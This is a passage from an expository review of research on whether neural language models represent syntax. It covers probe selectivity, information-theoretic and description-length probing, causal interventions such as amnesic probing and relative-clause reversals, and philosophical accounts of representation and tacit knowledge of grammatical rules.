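Adding the hidden layer raised part-of-speech accuracy by a tenth of a point and made the probe far better at memorising. On dependency links, the probe with the hidden layer learned the random rule slightly better than the grammatical one. When Hewitt and Liang cut the hidden layer to 10 units, the part-of-speech probe was still 97.2% accurate and its selectivity rose to 16.6. Selectivity can also change conclusions about where a model keeps information. The part-of-speech probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, 97.2% against 96.6%, but it was more selective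 on the second, at 31.4. It may have been more accurate on the first layer only because that layer makes individual words easier to identify.

Low selectivity shows only that a probe could have reached a good score by memorising. For the structural probe, there is also direct evidence against the objection. If its matrix could learn to parse from any informative vectors, it should have done well on the untrained LSTM layer, which is the same size as a trained one and also combines information from surrounding words, but it found fewer than 60% of the links there.

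### The same information as the sentence

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, deny that there is any difference between a probe that learns a task and a probe that finds the information already there. They define the information that activations R give about a grammatical property T as

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

where H(T) is the uncertainty about T beforehand and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows R. Since a real probe makes mistakes, it gives too low an estimate of this quantity. The most accurate probe comes closest, so on their account researchers should use the best probe they can build, however complex. They also object that selectivity penalises memorisation, although anyone who learns a language has to memorise its words.

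Their definition has an awkward consequence. BERT computes its activations from the sentence and nothing else, and processing a message can never add information to it. The activations therefore contain at most as much information about the tree as the sentence does. But two different sentences practically never produce identical activations, so in principle one could work back from the activations to the sentence. That too is only processing, so the sentence contains at most as much information as the activations. The two amounts must be equal:

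I(T; sentence) = I(T; activations)

If a network gives different sentences different activations, those activations contain as much information about syntax as the sentences themselves, just as an encrypted letter contains the same information as the original. We can therefore answer whether BERT's activations contain information about syntax without training a probe. The proof also applies to untrained networks that meet this condition. Pimentel and colleagues infer that we would learn about English, but not about BERT, from a perfect probe.

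Pimentel and colleagues also measured how much the context-sensitive vectors of multilingual BERT add to fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector. In English, the initial uncertainty about how two linked words are related, for example as subject and verb, was 4.48 bits. It fell to 1.00 with fastText and to 0.45 with BERT. They describe the difference of 0.55 bits as a gain of 12% of the initial uncertainty, the largest in any of their eleven languages, and conclude that BERT encodes little more about syntax than a simple baseline. One could also say that BERT removed more than half of the uncertainty that remained with fastText. For parts of speech the gains were smaller, and BERT did better than fastText in only five languages.

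### Ease of extraction

Defenders of the encoding view can accept the proof, because they claimed that a simple probe can recover the structure. A reader has to parse a written sentence to get its tree. If BERT turns the sentence into vectors from which a matrix can recover the tree, BERT has done most of the parsing. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge this reply but point out that ease of extraction needs a proper definition. The number of layers in a probe is not an adequate measure, because a network with one hidden layer can represent practically any function if the layer is wide enough.

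Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, offer a definition based on data compression. Suppose that Alice and Bob both have a model's activations for nearly a million words, but only Alice has the grammatical labels. She wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. She can send him a trained probe and then whatever he needs to correct its predictions:

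description length = bits for the probe − Σ log₂ p(correct label | activations)

The sum runs over all the words and is small in size when the probe gives the correct labels high probabilities. A complicated probe may be very accurate, but it takes many bits to send. Alternatively, Alice can send the first 0.1% of the labels uncompressed. She and Bob each train the same probe on these labels, use it to compress the next batch, and repeat this with larger and larger batches. This code is short if a probe can learn the task from a few examples. The two methods gave similar results.

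On ELMo's first layer, a probe with two hidden layers was 97.5% accurate for parts of speech and 91.9% accurate for random labels. The description lengths differed much more, at 85 kilobits for parts of speech and 470 for random labels, so sending the random labels took over five times as many bits. With ELMo's word vectors alone, the probe was more accurate on the random labels (96.3%) than on parts of speech (93.7%), but the random labels still took more bits, 267 kilobits against 163. Voita and Titov tried ten probe settings on these vectors, and accuracy ranked the two tasks wrongly in eight of them, while description length ranked them correctly in all ten.

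Ease of extraction can therefore be measured, and it differs between real grammar and random labels even though the proof about information is correct. But structure can be easy to extract without having been learned in training. Voita and Titov also probed a version of ELMo with random parameters above the word vectors. Labels for dependency links took 158 kilobits to encode with the word vectors alone, 103 with the first untrained layer and 80 with the first trained one. Much of the saving came from mixing each word's vector with its neighbours', which even a random network does. The drop from 103 to 80 shows what training contributed.

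Description length also depends on the kind of probe that Alice and Bob agree to use, so *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes whether information is present, whether a linear probe can recover it, and how complex a probe is needed. One reason to favour linear probes is that the components of a transformer layer begin by multiplying activations by matrices, so information that a matrix can easily extract is also easy for the next layer to extract.

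### Syntax and meaning

A probe may link words by relying on their meanings more than on syntax. In "The dog chased the ball", anyone who knows that dogs chase and balls get chased could guess how the words go together. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, trained probes on ordinary English and tested them on altered sentences. They replaced many of the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with invented words but kept the endings and the small grammatical words. The sentence about the keys might become "The dreels to the scrant are on the morb". Its tree stays the same, so a probe that depends only on syntax should do equally well on both versions.

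All the scores fell. When Hall Maudslay and Cotterell trained a probe to predict the tree itself, the share of true links it recovered fell by an average of 15.4 percentage points across BERT, its variant RoBERTa and GPT-2, though BERT stayed 20.4 points above a baseline without context. They scored the structural probe by how well its predicted distances correlated with the true ones. On this measure, BERT's lead over always guessing the most common tree for a sentence of that length shrank by 53%, from 0.078 to 0.037. GPT-2 scored 0.580, just below the 0.584 from linking each word to the next.

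Hall Maudslay and Cotterell drew no conclusion about what the models know. A probe trained only on ordinary sentences will learn to use meaning if it helps, even if a purely syntactic signal is available. They wanted to train the probes on nonsense too but did not have enough invented words. Their test is also harder than that of Gulordava and colleagues, whose nonsense sentences used real words. A model has learned in training that "cabinet" is a noun, but it has to infer from the context that "scrant" is one. The lower scores may partly reflect this difficulty.

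More recently, Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, tried to pull syntax and meaning apart inside DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters. They collected about 2,000 pairs of sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech and different meanings, such as "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "A clever fox hid behind a bush". Several pairs shared each sequence. When they averaged the activations for sentences with the same sequence, the meanings should have roughly cancelled out and left a vector S for what the sentences share. For the meaning of a sentence, they averaged its translations into six languages. They could then remove either component from the sentence's own vector X. For syntax the formula is

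X without syntax = X − (X·S / |S|²) S

which takes away the part of X that points in the direction of S. They tested the result by training a linear probe to name the sequence of parts of speech, and by checking how often a paraphrase of the sentence was among the three paraphrases with the most similar vectors.

| Removed from the sentence's vector | Correct part-of-speech sequence (%) | Paraphrase in top three (%) |
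|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85 | 85 |
| Syntax | 10 | 90 |
| Meaning | 85 | 66 |
| Syntax of an unrelated sentence | 81 | 85 |
| Meaning of an unrelated sentence | 85 | 83 |

Removing syntax almost destroyed the first ability and slightly improved the second, so the probe for parts of speech was not relying on meaning. Syntax and meaning were harder to separate when Acevedo and colleagues measured similarity by comparing which sentences were each other's nearest neighbours. Removing meaning hardly affected the similarity of sentences with the same syntax, but removing syntax made paraphrases noticeably less alike. Acevedo and colleagues suggest that syntax, such as which noun comes before the verb, carries some of the meaning.

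This partly answers Hall Maudslay and Cotterell, but "syntax" here means a sequence of parts of speech. "She cut the bread with a knife" and "She knew the man with a beard" have the same sequence but different trees, since the knife goes with the cutting and the beard goes with the man. Acevedo and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but they checked examples of every sequence and found that each tended to have one structure. Even so, a model could store the sequence without grouping the words into phrases. The sentences were also no longer than ten words, and the two components together made up only about 40% of the squared length of the vectors in the middle layers.

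### Attractors and long distances

The sentence about the keys is hard for the structural probe. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, trained the probe and a more elaborate version of it on activations from BERT-large and two 7-billion-parameter models, Mistral and Llama 2, then tested both on 80,000 sentences built from templates. In sentences like "The keys to the cabinet are big", the probe tended to link the verb to both "keys" and "cabinet", the error that agreement tests are supposed to detect. It made this error more often when the two nouns had the same number, so that either could agree with the verb.

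The distance between linked words affected the probe's accuracy most. Putting three words between a subject and its verb, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves", lowered accuracy by about 40 percentage points. Links deep inside a tree were also harder to recover. How predictable the words were made little difference, which counts against the idea that the probe mostly exploits familiar word combinations. The probe still did much better than a baseline that used the raw activations without a trained matrix. Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest that the models may encode syntax in a form no single matrix can capture, or that the probe learned to favour neighbouring words because most links in its training text were between neighbours. Some of the errors may also come from the models rather than the probe.

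Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, scored the probe separately on 41 grammatical relations in five models. It did best on links involving fixed expressions and small grammatical words, and worst on links between whole clauses, such as the one between "burned" and "forgot" in "the cookies burned because I forgot them in the oven". How common a relation was did not explain its score. The distance between the linked words explained much of the variation, and so did the variety of the relation's heads, the words that other words depend on. The more varied the heads, the less often the probe found the link. In a grammar, a subject is a subject whatever the verb, so Vigneaux and colleagues see this as a limit on how abstractly the models encode syntax.

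### Probe scores and grammatical behaviour

If models rely on trees to choose grammatical sentences, those with more accurate trees should do better on minimal pairs. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* with 32 models of up to 8 billion parameters. They trained three probes on each model, including the structural probe, and measured how well the probes recovered the trees of the grammatical sentences in BLiMP. They compared these scores with the models' accuracy on the BLiMP pairs.

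None of the probes' scores were significantly related to models' overall accuracy. The structural probe's scores accounted for about 5% of the differences in accuracy between models, which could easily be chance. On subject-verb agreement, models with better trees did slightly worse, though that could also be chance. The only significant result among the 13 areas was for reflexive agreement, as in "Many girls insulted themselves". Agarwal and colleagues are wary of this result because the scores of a fourth probe, which they had trained to recover similarities between words rather than syntax, predicted accuracy on irregular verb forms. An isolated correlation may therefore mean nothing.

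On four of the hardest sets of sentence pairs, they also checked whether the structural probe found the link that should determine which sentence is grammatical, such as the one between the subject and the verb, and whether the model preferred the grammatical sentence. If the model used that link, the probe and the model should usually succeed or fail together. In three of the four sets, their results matched only 40–60% of the time for most models, and two coin tosses would match 50% of the time. The probe's trees were also generally no better for the sentences that models got right. At least five models showed such a difference in only 8 of BLiMP's 67 sets. This fits the review by Graichen and colleagues, in which probes succeeded about equally often on constructions that are easy for models and constructions that are hard for them.

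Agarwal and colleagues conclude that behavioural tests remain the best measure of what a model knows about syntax. Their results seriously undermine the use of probe scores to measure grammatical ability. They are weaker evidence against the claim that models encode trees, because the probe is least reliable on long links and attractors, which are common in difficult minimal pairs. A model might encode the right link in a form that the probe misses.

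Probes for grammaticality itself agree better with behaviour. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) compares how well a probe and the model's probabilities pick out the grammatical sentence in a minimal pair. The probe did up to 13.4 percentage points worse in small models, but the gap closed as models grew, and in some large models the probe did up to 6.9 points better. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026), probes trained on BLiMP were 99% accurate on a separate set of artificial examples in six models from the Llama, Gemma and OLMo families. However, these probes detect only whether a sentence is grammatical, and a model could get that right without building a tree.

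Agarwal and colleagues did not alter any activations. Even if probe scores predicted a model's behaviour perfectly, the model might not use the trees, because whatever improves a model's grammar might also make its trees easier for a probe to read.

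## The use view: representation requires that the model rely on the information

On the use view, a model's activations represent a grammatical property only if the model relies on that information to predict words. In a looser sense, one thing represents another if the two merely vary together. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of heart rate, which rises and falls with a person's excitement and so loosely represents it. Similarly, when a probe finds grammatical number in a model's activations, it may have found only a quantity that varies with the number of the subject and has no influence on the verb. Showing that the model uses the information therefore requires interventions as well as probes.

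### Why philosophers want a stricter meaning

In machine learning, "representation" can mean almost any internal state of a network. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, think this works well enough for engineering, where people mostly want to compare and improve such states. The philosopher William Ramsey objected in 2017 that the word, used this broadly, covers every causal step between input and output, which he called "an utterly vacuous outlook". If every activation vector is a representation by definition, saying that BERT has representations tells us nothing about it.

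Baker and colleagues distinguish three levels. A state may carry information, it may carry it in a form the system could use, or the system may use it. For example, the signals leaving the retina carry information about which object a person is looking at, but the brain must process them extensively before a simple decoder could read it. A linear probe tests for information in a usable form, so the encoding view belongs at the second level. Baker and colleagues don't rank the levels, since each suits some kinds of research. But people who say that a model knows agreement usually want to explain why it writes "are", and information the model doesn't use can't explain that.

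Correlation also leaves open what a state represents. Landau and Keren illustrate this with a brain state that is usually caused by dogs but can also be caused by a horse in bad light. If the state represents whatever causes it, it represents "dog or horse in bad light" and can never be wrong. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. It also applies to a network state that usually occurs when the subject is plural but also occurs after "The key to the cabinets". Either the state misrepresents the subject as plural, or it correctly represents "plural subject or plural noun nearby".

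A common answer is that a state represents what it has the function of indicating, even when it fails to indicate it. Evolution can give states this function in animals. In Nicholas Shea's 2018 theory, learning can too, which matters for language models because they did not evolve. Shea holds that a component represents a property if it carries information about the property and this helps explain how the system performs a task that it performs reliably because of selection or learning. Next-word prediction is plausibly such a task. Suppose training has shaped a network to use a certain state to choose verbs. If that state leads the network to choose "are" after "The key to the cabinets", the state misrepresents the subject.

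### Harding's three criteria

Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* turns ideas like these into tests that researchers can run. A pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property (information), the system uses that information to perform a task (use), and the activations could in principle get the property wrong (misrepresentation). Harding offers these criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation more than as a strict definition.

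For the information criterion, a successful probe is enough. The use criterion requires an intervention that makes the activations less informative about the property. Let h be an activation vector, a(h) the same vector after the intervention, and g a probe that gives a probability for each value of the property. Then the intervention must satisfy

H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h))

where H is the uncertainty in the probe's answer. A probe that gave "plural" a probability of 95% might give it 50% afterwards. Nobody knows exactly how the later layers read the vector, so Harding requires this of every accurate probe that could plausibly stand in for them. Other information should survive, so a probe g′ for any other property should give nearly the same answer as before:

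g′(a(h)) ≈ g′(h)

If the output then gets worse in the expected way, the model was using the information. Suppose a model gives "is" 99% and "are" 1% after "The man with the children". If the intervention changes this to 50% each, the model has lost the information about number. If the intervention changes it to 99% "was" and 1% "were", the prediction may be worse, but the model still favors the singular.

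Harding explains misrepresentation with a hypothetical error. Suppose developers have trained BERT to classify sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical, and it wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room". A researcher suspects that BERT represents "waltzes" as a verb, as in "she waltzes". To test this, the researcher changes the activations until part-of-speech probes classify the word as a noun, while leaving other information unchanged. If the explanation is right, BERT should now give a higher probability to "grammatical". If the probability doesn't rise, the error has some other cause or lies in another part of the network. A model whose activations carried no information about parts of speech could make the same mistake without misrepresenting anything.

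### Yetman's four conditions

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives four conditions that are together sufficient for representation, without claiming that all are necessary. An internal state R represents a feature z if R carries information about z, the system can exploit this information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to z, and R plays a part in the mechanism behind that behaviour.

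"Information" here means mutual information, the measure that Pimentel and colleagues applied to probes:

I(R, z) = H(z) − H(z | R)

Suppose singular and plural subjects are equally common, so that H(z) is 1 bit. If R always allows a guess with 90% confidence, the remaining uncertainty H(z | R) is about 0.47 bits, and R carries about 0.53 bits of information about number. Any amount above zero meets Yetman's condition, which is very easy to satisfy, so whether R counts as a representation depends mostly on the other three conditions.

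For the sentence about the keys, R might be part of the vector for "cabinet" and z the number of the subject. If a simple probe can recover z from R, that suggests later layers could use it too. The behaviour is robust if the model also gets the verb right when the wording changes, which a look-up table of memorised sentences would fail to do. Testing the last condition again requires an intervention. R would have a role in agreement if altering it spoiled the choice of verb, but not if the change only made the model worse at telling dogs from horses.

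Harding treats representation as relative to a task. Yetman disagrees, comparing this to crediting someone with a map of Toronto only for the trip from Union Station to the Eaton Centre. We attribute a map to someone to explain how they can get between any two places in the city. By that standard, a model that represents the number of "keys" should be able to use that information for more than verbs, for instance to choose "themselves" over "itself". Yetman accepts that tying representation to a task does little harm in practical research. Most experiments can support only task-relative claims, because they test a single task such as agreement. Whether one mechanism serves several constructions is a separate empirical question.

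Harding and Yetman also disagree about whether a representation must be able to misrepresent. Harding says it must, because representations should explain failures as well as successes. Yetman replies that accuracy alone explains neither. A driver who holds an accurate map upside down will reliably get lost, while a driver who stays on the highways will do well with a map that is accurate only about the highways. Yetman also points out that knowledge can't be false, so if knowledge is a kind of representation, some representations can't misrepresent.

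These examples count more against Harding's reason for the criterion than against the criterion itself. The upside-down map could still have had a street in the wrong place. And if a state could not be wrong under any circumstances, Fodor's problem would return, because whatever triggered the state would count as part of its content. The state that makes up a person's knowledge of where their keys are might also have been a false belief if someone had moved the keys. Still, Yetman is right that a bad output need not come from a bad representation. It could come from what Baker and colleagues call misuse. People who put on glasses that shift the image sideways reach to one side of an object, although their visual system still has all the information it needs to locate the object. A network could likewise carry "plural" correctly as far as the verb and then use it badly.

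### Correcting the subject's number

The experiments that come closest to these criteria are early ones on small models, mostly BERT. In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) studied an even older model, the English LSTM that Gulordava and colleagues had tested on long-distance agreement. They trained linear probes to predict the main verb's number from the LSTM's activations at each word. The probe on the upper memory cells averaged 91% accuracy on sentences where the LSTM went on to choose the right verb, and 65% where it chose the wrong one. The two groups of sentences already differed at the subject, before any attractor, which suggests that the LSTM often stored the number badly from the start.

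Giulianelli and colleagues therefore tried to repair the information about the subject's number just after the subject. They paused the LSTM at that point, compared the probe's prediction with the correct number, and computed how each activation would have to change to reduce the probe's error. They moved the activations a small step in that direction and let the LSTM process the rest of the sentence without further changes. In "An official estimate issued in 2003 suggests", the LSTM had originally scored "suggest" slightly higher than "suggests" (−5.70 against −5.75, where closer to zero is better). After the correction, the scores were −6.44 for "suggest" and −5.69 for "suggests".

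Over the whole test, accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on ordinary sentences and from 70.7% to 75.6% on nonsense ones. The test set is small, so these gains are only about three more correct answers out of 41 and 18 more out of 369. But accuracy rose on both kinds of sentence, and random interference would more likely lower it than raise it. This is close to Harding's test for misrepresentation, since correcting the stored number corrected the verb.

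However, the correction fixed only about a third of the errors on ordinary sentences and a sixth on nonsense sentences. The correction may have been too small, an attractor may have corrupted the number information later in the sentence, or the LSTM may have encoded the right number but used it incorrectly.

### Removing a property

Another approach is to delete a property from the model's activations and see what the model can no longer do. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this with BERT in *Amnesic Probing*. They trained a linear probe for a property such as part of speech, found the directions in the activations that the probe relied on, and removed them with the formula that Acevedo and colleagues later used to remove syntax.

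They then trained another probe on what was left, removed its directions too, and repeated this until no linear probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. They then passed the resulting vectors to BERT's output layer, which predicts words.

Any deletion might harm a model, so they also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. The table gives their results for hidden words that BERT had to predict. BERT got about 57% of these words right before any deletion.

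| Property removed | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before removal (%) | Words right after removal (%) | Words right after random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of dependency link | 820 | 71.2 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 675 | 78.3 | 6.0 | 24.7 |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 240 | 84.4 | 33.3 | 54.6 |
| Type of name (person, place and so on) | 95 | 90.7 | 48.4 | 56.9 |
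| Start of a phrase | 35 | 85.5 | 56.9 | 57.5 |
| End of a phrase | 52 | 83.2 | 56.2 | 57.3 |

Removing information about the 12 parts of speech had the clearest effect. It lowered BERT's accuracy by almost 24 percentage points, while removing random directions lowered it by about 2. Removing information about phrase boundaries had hardly any effect, although a probe could identify them about 84% of the time, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common answer. BERT therefore seems to carry information about phrase boundaries at this last stage without using it. Elazar and colleagues suggest that earlier layers may already have used it.

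The result for dependency links doesn't show whether BERT relies on them. A BERT vector has only 768 numbers, so 820 deletions left nothing of it, and random deletions did just as much damage. When the word in question was left unmasked, the method removed 738 directions for the same property. Accuracy fell from 94.1% to 7.1%, but random deletion also lowered it to 12.3%. Elazar and colleagues count dependency links among the properties that matter to BERT, but most of that drop could have come from how much they deleted.

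They also found no relation between how well a probe recovered a property and how much BERT's performance fell when that property was removed. This is a weak statistical test because it covers only six properties, but the phrase boundaries alone show that a probe can accurately recover a property the model doesn't use.

### Grammatical number in BERT

*Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) applies the same deletion method to a task that requires information about grammatical number. BERT had to fill the gap in sentences such as "The boy that holds the keys ___ to the movies", where the correct verb is "goes", not "go". Without information about the number of "boy", a model can only guess. Removing the directions that encode number did make BERT worse at agreement, and Lasri and colleagues conclude that BERT relies on a linear encoding of number.

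Lasri and colleagues also found that BERT uses separate encodings of number for nouns and verbs. A probe would not have revealed this, since a single linear probe trained on both recovered number almost perfectly from each, as if there were one encoding. They call an encoding functional if the model relies on it, and spurious if a probe can read it but the model doesn't rely on it. By following the functional encodings through BERT's 12 layers, they found that number passes from the noun to its verb between the third and eighth layers, mostly indirectly, through the vectors of other words.

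Hao (2023) reports a similar path in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*. The encoding starts at the subject and reaches the verb by the final layer. When the sentence contains another clue to the subject's number, such as a second verb that agrees with it, the encoding also spreads to other words in the middle layers. Altering the encoding predictably changed how accurately BERT chose verb forms. Earlier experiments had found smaller effects, which suggested that linear encodings influence a model but that something else, perhaps nonlinear, has a larger effect. Hao argues that the linear encoding determines the verb form in BERT. For this property of this model, the result is about as strong a case for use as the early experiments provide.

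### Moving a verb into a relative clause

Deleting information shows that a model needs it, but reveals less about how the model uses it. In *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021) instead reversed the information about whether a word is inside a relative clause. In "The skater the officers love ___ happy", the missing verb is outside the relative clause "the officers love", so it agrees with "skater" and should be "is". If BERT uses the clause boundary as English grammar requires, altering the vector for the missing verb to indicate that it is inside the clause should make BERT favour "are", which agrees with "officers".

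They used probes to find eight perpendicular directions that separate words inside relative clauses from words outside them. If each w is one of these directions, with length 1, and h_rest is the part of the vector that lies in none of them, the two altered vectors are

h_inside = h_rest + 4 Σ |w·h| w

h_outside = h_rest − 4 Σ |w·h| w

In the first, every component points to the "inside" side, whatever it indicated before, and in the second every component points the other way. The factor of 4 makes the change stronger, and other values gave similar trends. Ravfogel and colleagues made the change in one layer at a time, let the later layers run as usual, and measured

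P(error) = P(wrong verb) / (P(wrong verb) + P(right verb))

where the only two verbs are "is" and "are". They did this for 1,750 sentences of each construction, in BERT models with between 2 and 24 layers.

Probes could distinguish the inside of a clause from the outside in every layer of these models. But changing this information affected the verb as the grammar predicts only in the middle layers, where changes toward "inside" produced more errors and changes toward "outside" produced fewer. A researcher who relied only on probes would have concluded that all the layers played the same role.

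Two design choices make the result more convincing. First, all the verbs in the sentences used to find the directions were in the past tense, which hardly ever shows number in English. The directions were therefore unlikely to encode the verb's number, which could have changed the answer directly. Second, the same words appeared inside a relative clause in some sentences and outside one in others, as with "book" in "My cousin that liked the book hated movies" and "My cousin liked the book and hated movies", so the probes could not succeed just by recognising particular words.

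### Damage beyond the target

An intervention may change more than researchers intend. Harding describes a case in which BERT correctly prefers "waves" to "wave" in "The man with the children ___ at us". A researcher removes number from the activations, and BERT then gives both verbs about the same probability, as expected. But BERT would also produce this output if the deletion had left the number of both nouns intact and scrambled the information about sentence structure needed to identify the subject.

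Repeated deletion is especially open to this objection because it removes every trace of a property that a linear probe can find, and a direction that carries number may carry other things too. Elazar and colleagues checked for this in two ways. They deleted random directions for comparison, and they gave BERT back the true value of the deleted property and retrained its output layer. For the 12 parts of speech, accuracy on hidden words recovered from 33.3% to 66.5%, above where it started, so the deletion had probably not destroyed much else that BERT needed. For dependency links it reached only 20.5%. Retraining favors recovery, though, because the new output layer can learn to rely on the label in ways the original never did. Deleting random directions is also a weak check if most of them carry little that the model needs.

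Harding proposes using probes to check that the intervention has left other properties intact. Nobody can check every property, so Harding suggests checking those that appear in some plausible rival explanation. In the example of the man and the children, these would include the structure of the sentence. Sometimes two properties may be so closely linked that no intervention can change one without changing the other. Harding accepts that it may then be indeterminate which of them the activations represent.

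Damage to the model is a less likely explanation for the effects of corrections and reversals, because these interventions are expected to change its behavior in a specific way. A model with scrambled activations might well choose verbs at random, but it would be unlikely to start getting difficult sentences right or to switch to verbs that agree in number with the noun inside the clause. Giulianelli and colleagues also compared the LSTM's general predictions with and without their correction and found no large differences.

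Interventions can also miss information that a model does use. Repeated deletion removes only what a linear probe can find, and a nonlinear probe can sometimes still recover the property. A network may also have a backup mechanism. Yetman compares this to a house that catches fire from burning grease and from lightning at the same moment, so that preventing either fire alone would not have saved it. In *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, Lovering and Pavlick (2022) could remove one concept from image models, such as the shape of an object, and leave the others intact, but the models' answers did not change as they should have if they depended on that concept. Since Lovering and Pavlick removed only the most prominent direction for each concept, the models may have used what remained. An intervention that has no effect, as with BERT's phrase boundaries, is therefore weaker evidence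 than one that has a large effect of the predicted kind.

Even a clean intervention with a large effect can leave it unclear what the activations represent. Baker and colleagues mention a region of the frog's brain that responds to small dark moving spots and makes the frog snap at prey. Biologists have known for decades that the region causes this behaviour but still disagree about what it represents. The same problem arises for the number signal in a language model. Since "keys" is both the subject and the first noun of its sentence, reversing the signal would change the verb whether the signal represented the number of the subject or the number of the first noun. To find out which it represents, researchers need to swap activations between sentences in which the subject is not the first noun.

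## The tacit knowledge view: one internal cause behind many sentences

On the tacit knowledge view, a model knows a rule of agreement only if a single internal cause is behind its choice of verb form in all the sentences the rule covers. Showing that the model uses grammatical number is not enough, because it might have a separate habit for each verb, or even for each noun-verb pair, and each habit could use number. Philosophers developed the tacit knowledge view with human speakers in mind, after W. V. Quine questioned Chomsky's claim that speakers follow rules they cannot state.

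### Rules that fit and rules that guide

Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, distinguished rules that fit behaviour from rules that guide it. A rule fits behaviour if it describes the behaviour correctly, as the law of falling bodies describes a falling stone. A rule guides behaviour if it is one of the causes, and for that Quine required that the person know the rule and be able to state it. He imagined two Danish schools that teach boys English from different grammar books, whose rules allow exactly the same sentences. The boys all end up sounding alike, so both sets of rules fit every boy's speech, but each set guides only the boys who learned it.

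Chomsky holds that one particular grammar guides native speakers, even though they are unaware of it. Quine asked what could make this true if a rival grammar allows exactly the same sentences. Suppose one grammar divides "the keys to the cabinet" into "the keys" and "to the cabinet", while another divides it into "the" and "keys to the cabinet". Both produce the same phrase, and both can make the verb that follows plural. Quine argued that asking speakers which division is correct would not help, because linguists have not yet explained what the question means.

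The same problem arises for agreement. Ten nouns, each in the singular and the plural, combine with ten verbs to form 20 × 10 = 200 sentences like "The key falls" and "The keys fall". One set of rules is a list of 200 entries, such as "After 'the keys', use 'fall'". Another has only 31, of which 20 give the number of each noun form, 10 give the two forms of each verb, and one makes the verb agree with the noun in number. Both sets produce the same sentences, so no sentence can show which set a speaker follows.

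Quine allowed that speakers might really favour one of two equivalent grammars, but he thought the difference must then show up in how they would behave in some observable situation, and not just in which sentences they accept. Chomsky replied that more than one theory fits the evidence in every science, and that linguists can choose between grammars as physicists choose between theories. King, in *Quine and Chomsky*, reports a general consensus that this reply settled the matter, but argues that it did not. The reply gives linguists a reason to prefer the set of 31 rules as a theory, but it doesn't identify the fact about a speaker that would make the theory true.

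### One cause for all the cases

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language*, a widely accepted view is that speakers have an explicit internal representation of the rules and use it when they speak and understand. In 1981 the philosopher Gareth Evans proposed a weaker requirement, that someone who tacitly knows a set of rules has one disposition for each expression the rules treat separately. In the example above, a speaker with the list would have 200 dispositions, while a speaker with the shorter set would have one for each noun form and each verb.

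Evans was writing about theories of meaning, and the usual example has ten names and ten predicates that combine into 100 sentences. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (Thornton, 2020) explains that the evidence for one theory over another comes from how speakers gain and lose abilities. Suppose a speaker who learns a new name in one sentence can immediately use it with all ten predicates, and a patient who forgets a name loses all ten of its sentences at once. We would expect this if a single state underlay the use of each name, but it would be a strange coincidence if the speaker had stored every sentence separately.

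According to Martin Davies, a speaker tacitly knows a rule if one component or mechanism, which he calls a causal common factor, helps produce all the cases the rule covers. Two speakers could therefore agree about every sentence and still differ in what they tacitly know.

Consider two networks that both get all 200 sentences right. The first has a separate cell for each combination of noun form and verb, and that cell alone determines the verb's ending. The second computes a single number, n, from the noun. It is 1 for a plural noun and −1 for a singular one, and the network then chooses the verb form by

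score of plural form − score of singular form = c × n

where c is a positive constant. A behavioural test cannot distinguish the two networks, but an intervention can. If a researcher reverses the output of one cell in the first network, "The keys fall" becomes "The keys falls" and the other 199 sentences stay the same. If the researcher reverses the sign of n in the second, every verb changes.

We can therefore judge how general a cause is by how many sentences change when a researcher intervenes on it. The table gives this number for interventions that reverse different components.

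| Component reversed | Sentences that change, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| One cell of the list | 1 |
| The stored number of "keys" | 10 |
| An agreement rule belonging to one verb | 20 |
| The number variable that all the sentences pass through | 200 |

The row for a single verb's rule corresponds to a third set of rules, which replaces the general rule of agreement with a separate instruction for each verb, such as "Use 'falls' after a singular noun and 'fall' after a plural one". All ten instructions could use the same variable n, so reversing n would still change every verb. To find out whether the network has one rule or ten, the researcher would have to alter the step that turns n into a verb form. If there is one rule, all the verbs change together, and if there are ten, the researcher has to alter each rule separately. Davies applied a similar idea to speakers, using a third theory of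 meaning. The pattern of changes when the speaker revises one part distinguishes this theory from the one with a general rule.

### Losing information and revising it

Davies also saw that a pattern of losses can be misleading. In Davies's example, as Thornton describes it, a speaker has memorised the meanings of all 100 sentences one by one and stores them in a grid of ten rows and ten columns. The cells need two kinds of nutrient to keep working. When the supply fails, the speaker loses the ten sentences with a certain name, or the ten with a certain predicate, exactly as if the speaker had forgotten one word. But the speaker never had separate knowledge of that word. The ten sentences are lost together because their cells share a supply line, which would have worked the same way whatever the cells contained.

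Davies concluded that a common cause is enough only if it is sensitive to the information involved. Revision seems to illustrate this. If one state stores what a name means, a speaker who learns that the name refers to someone else should change how they understand all ten sentences, but the speaker with the grid has to rewrite ten cells. Thornton doubts that this solves the problem, because someone might describe a similar case in which merely physical connections produce the right revisions. He thinks Davies still needs an account of what makes a cause informational.

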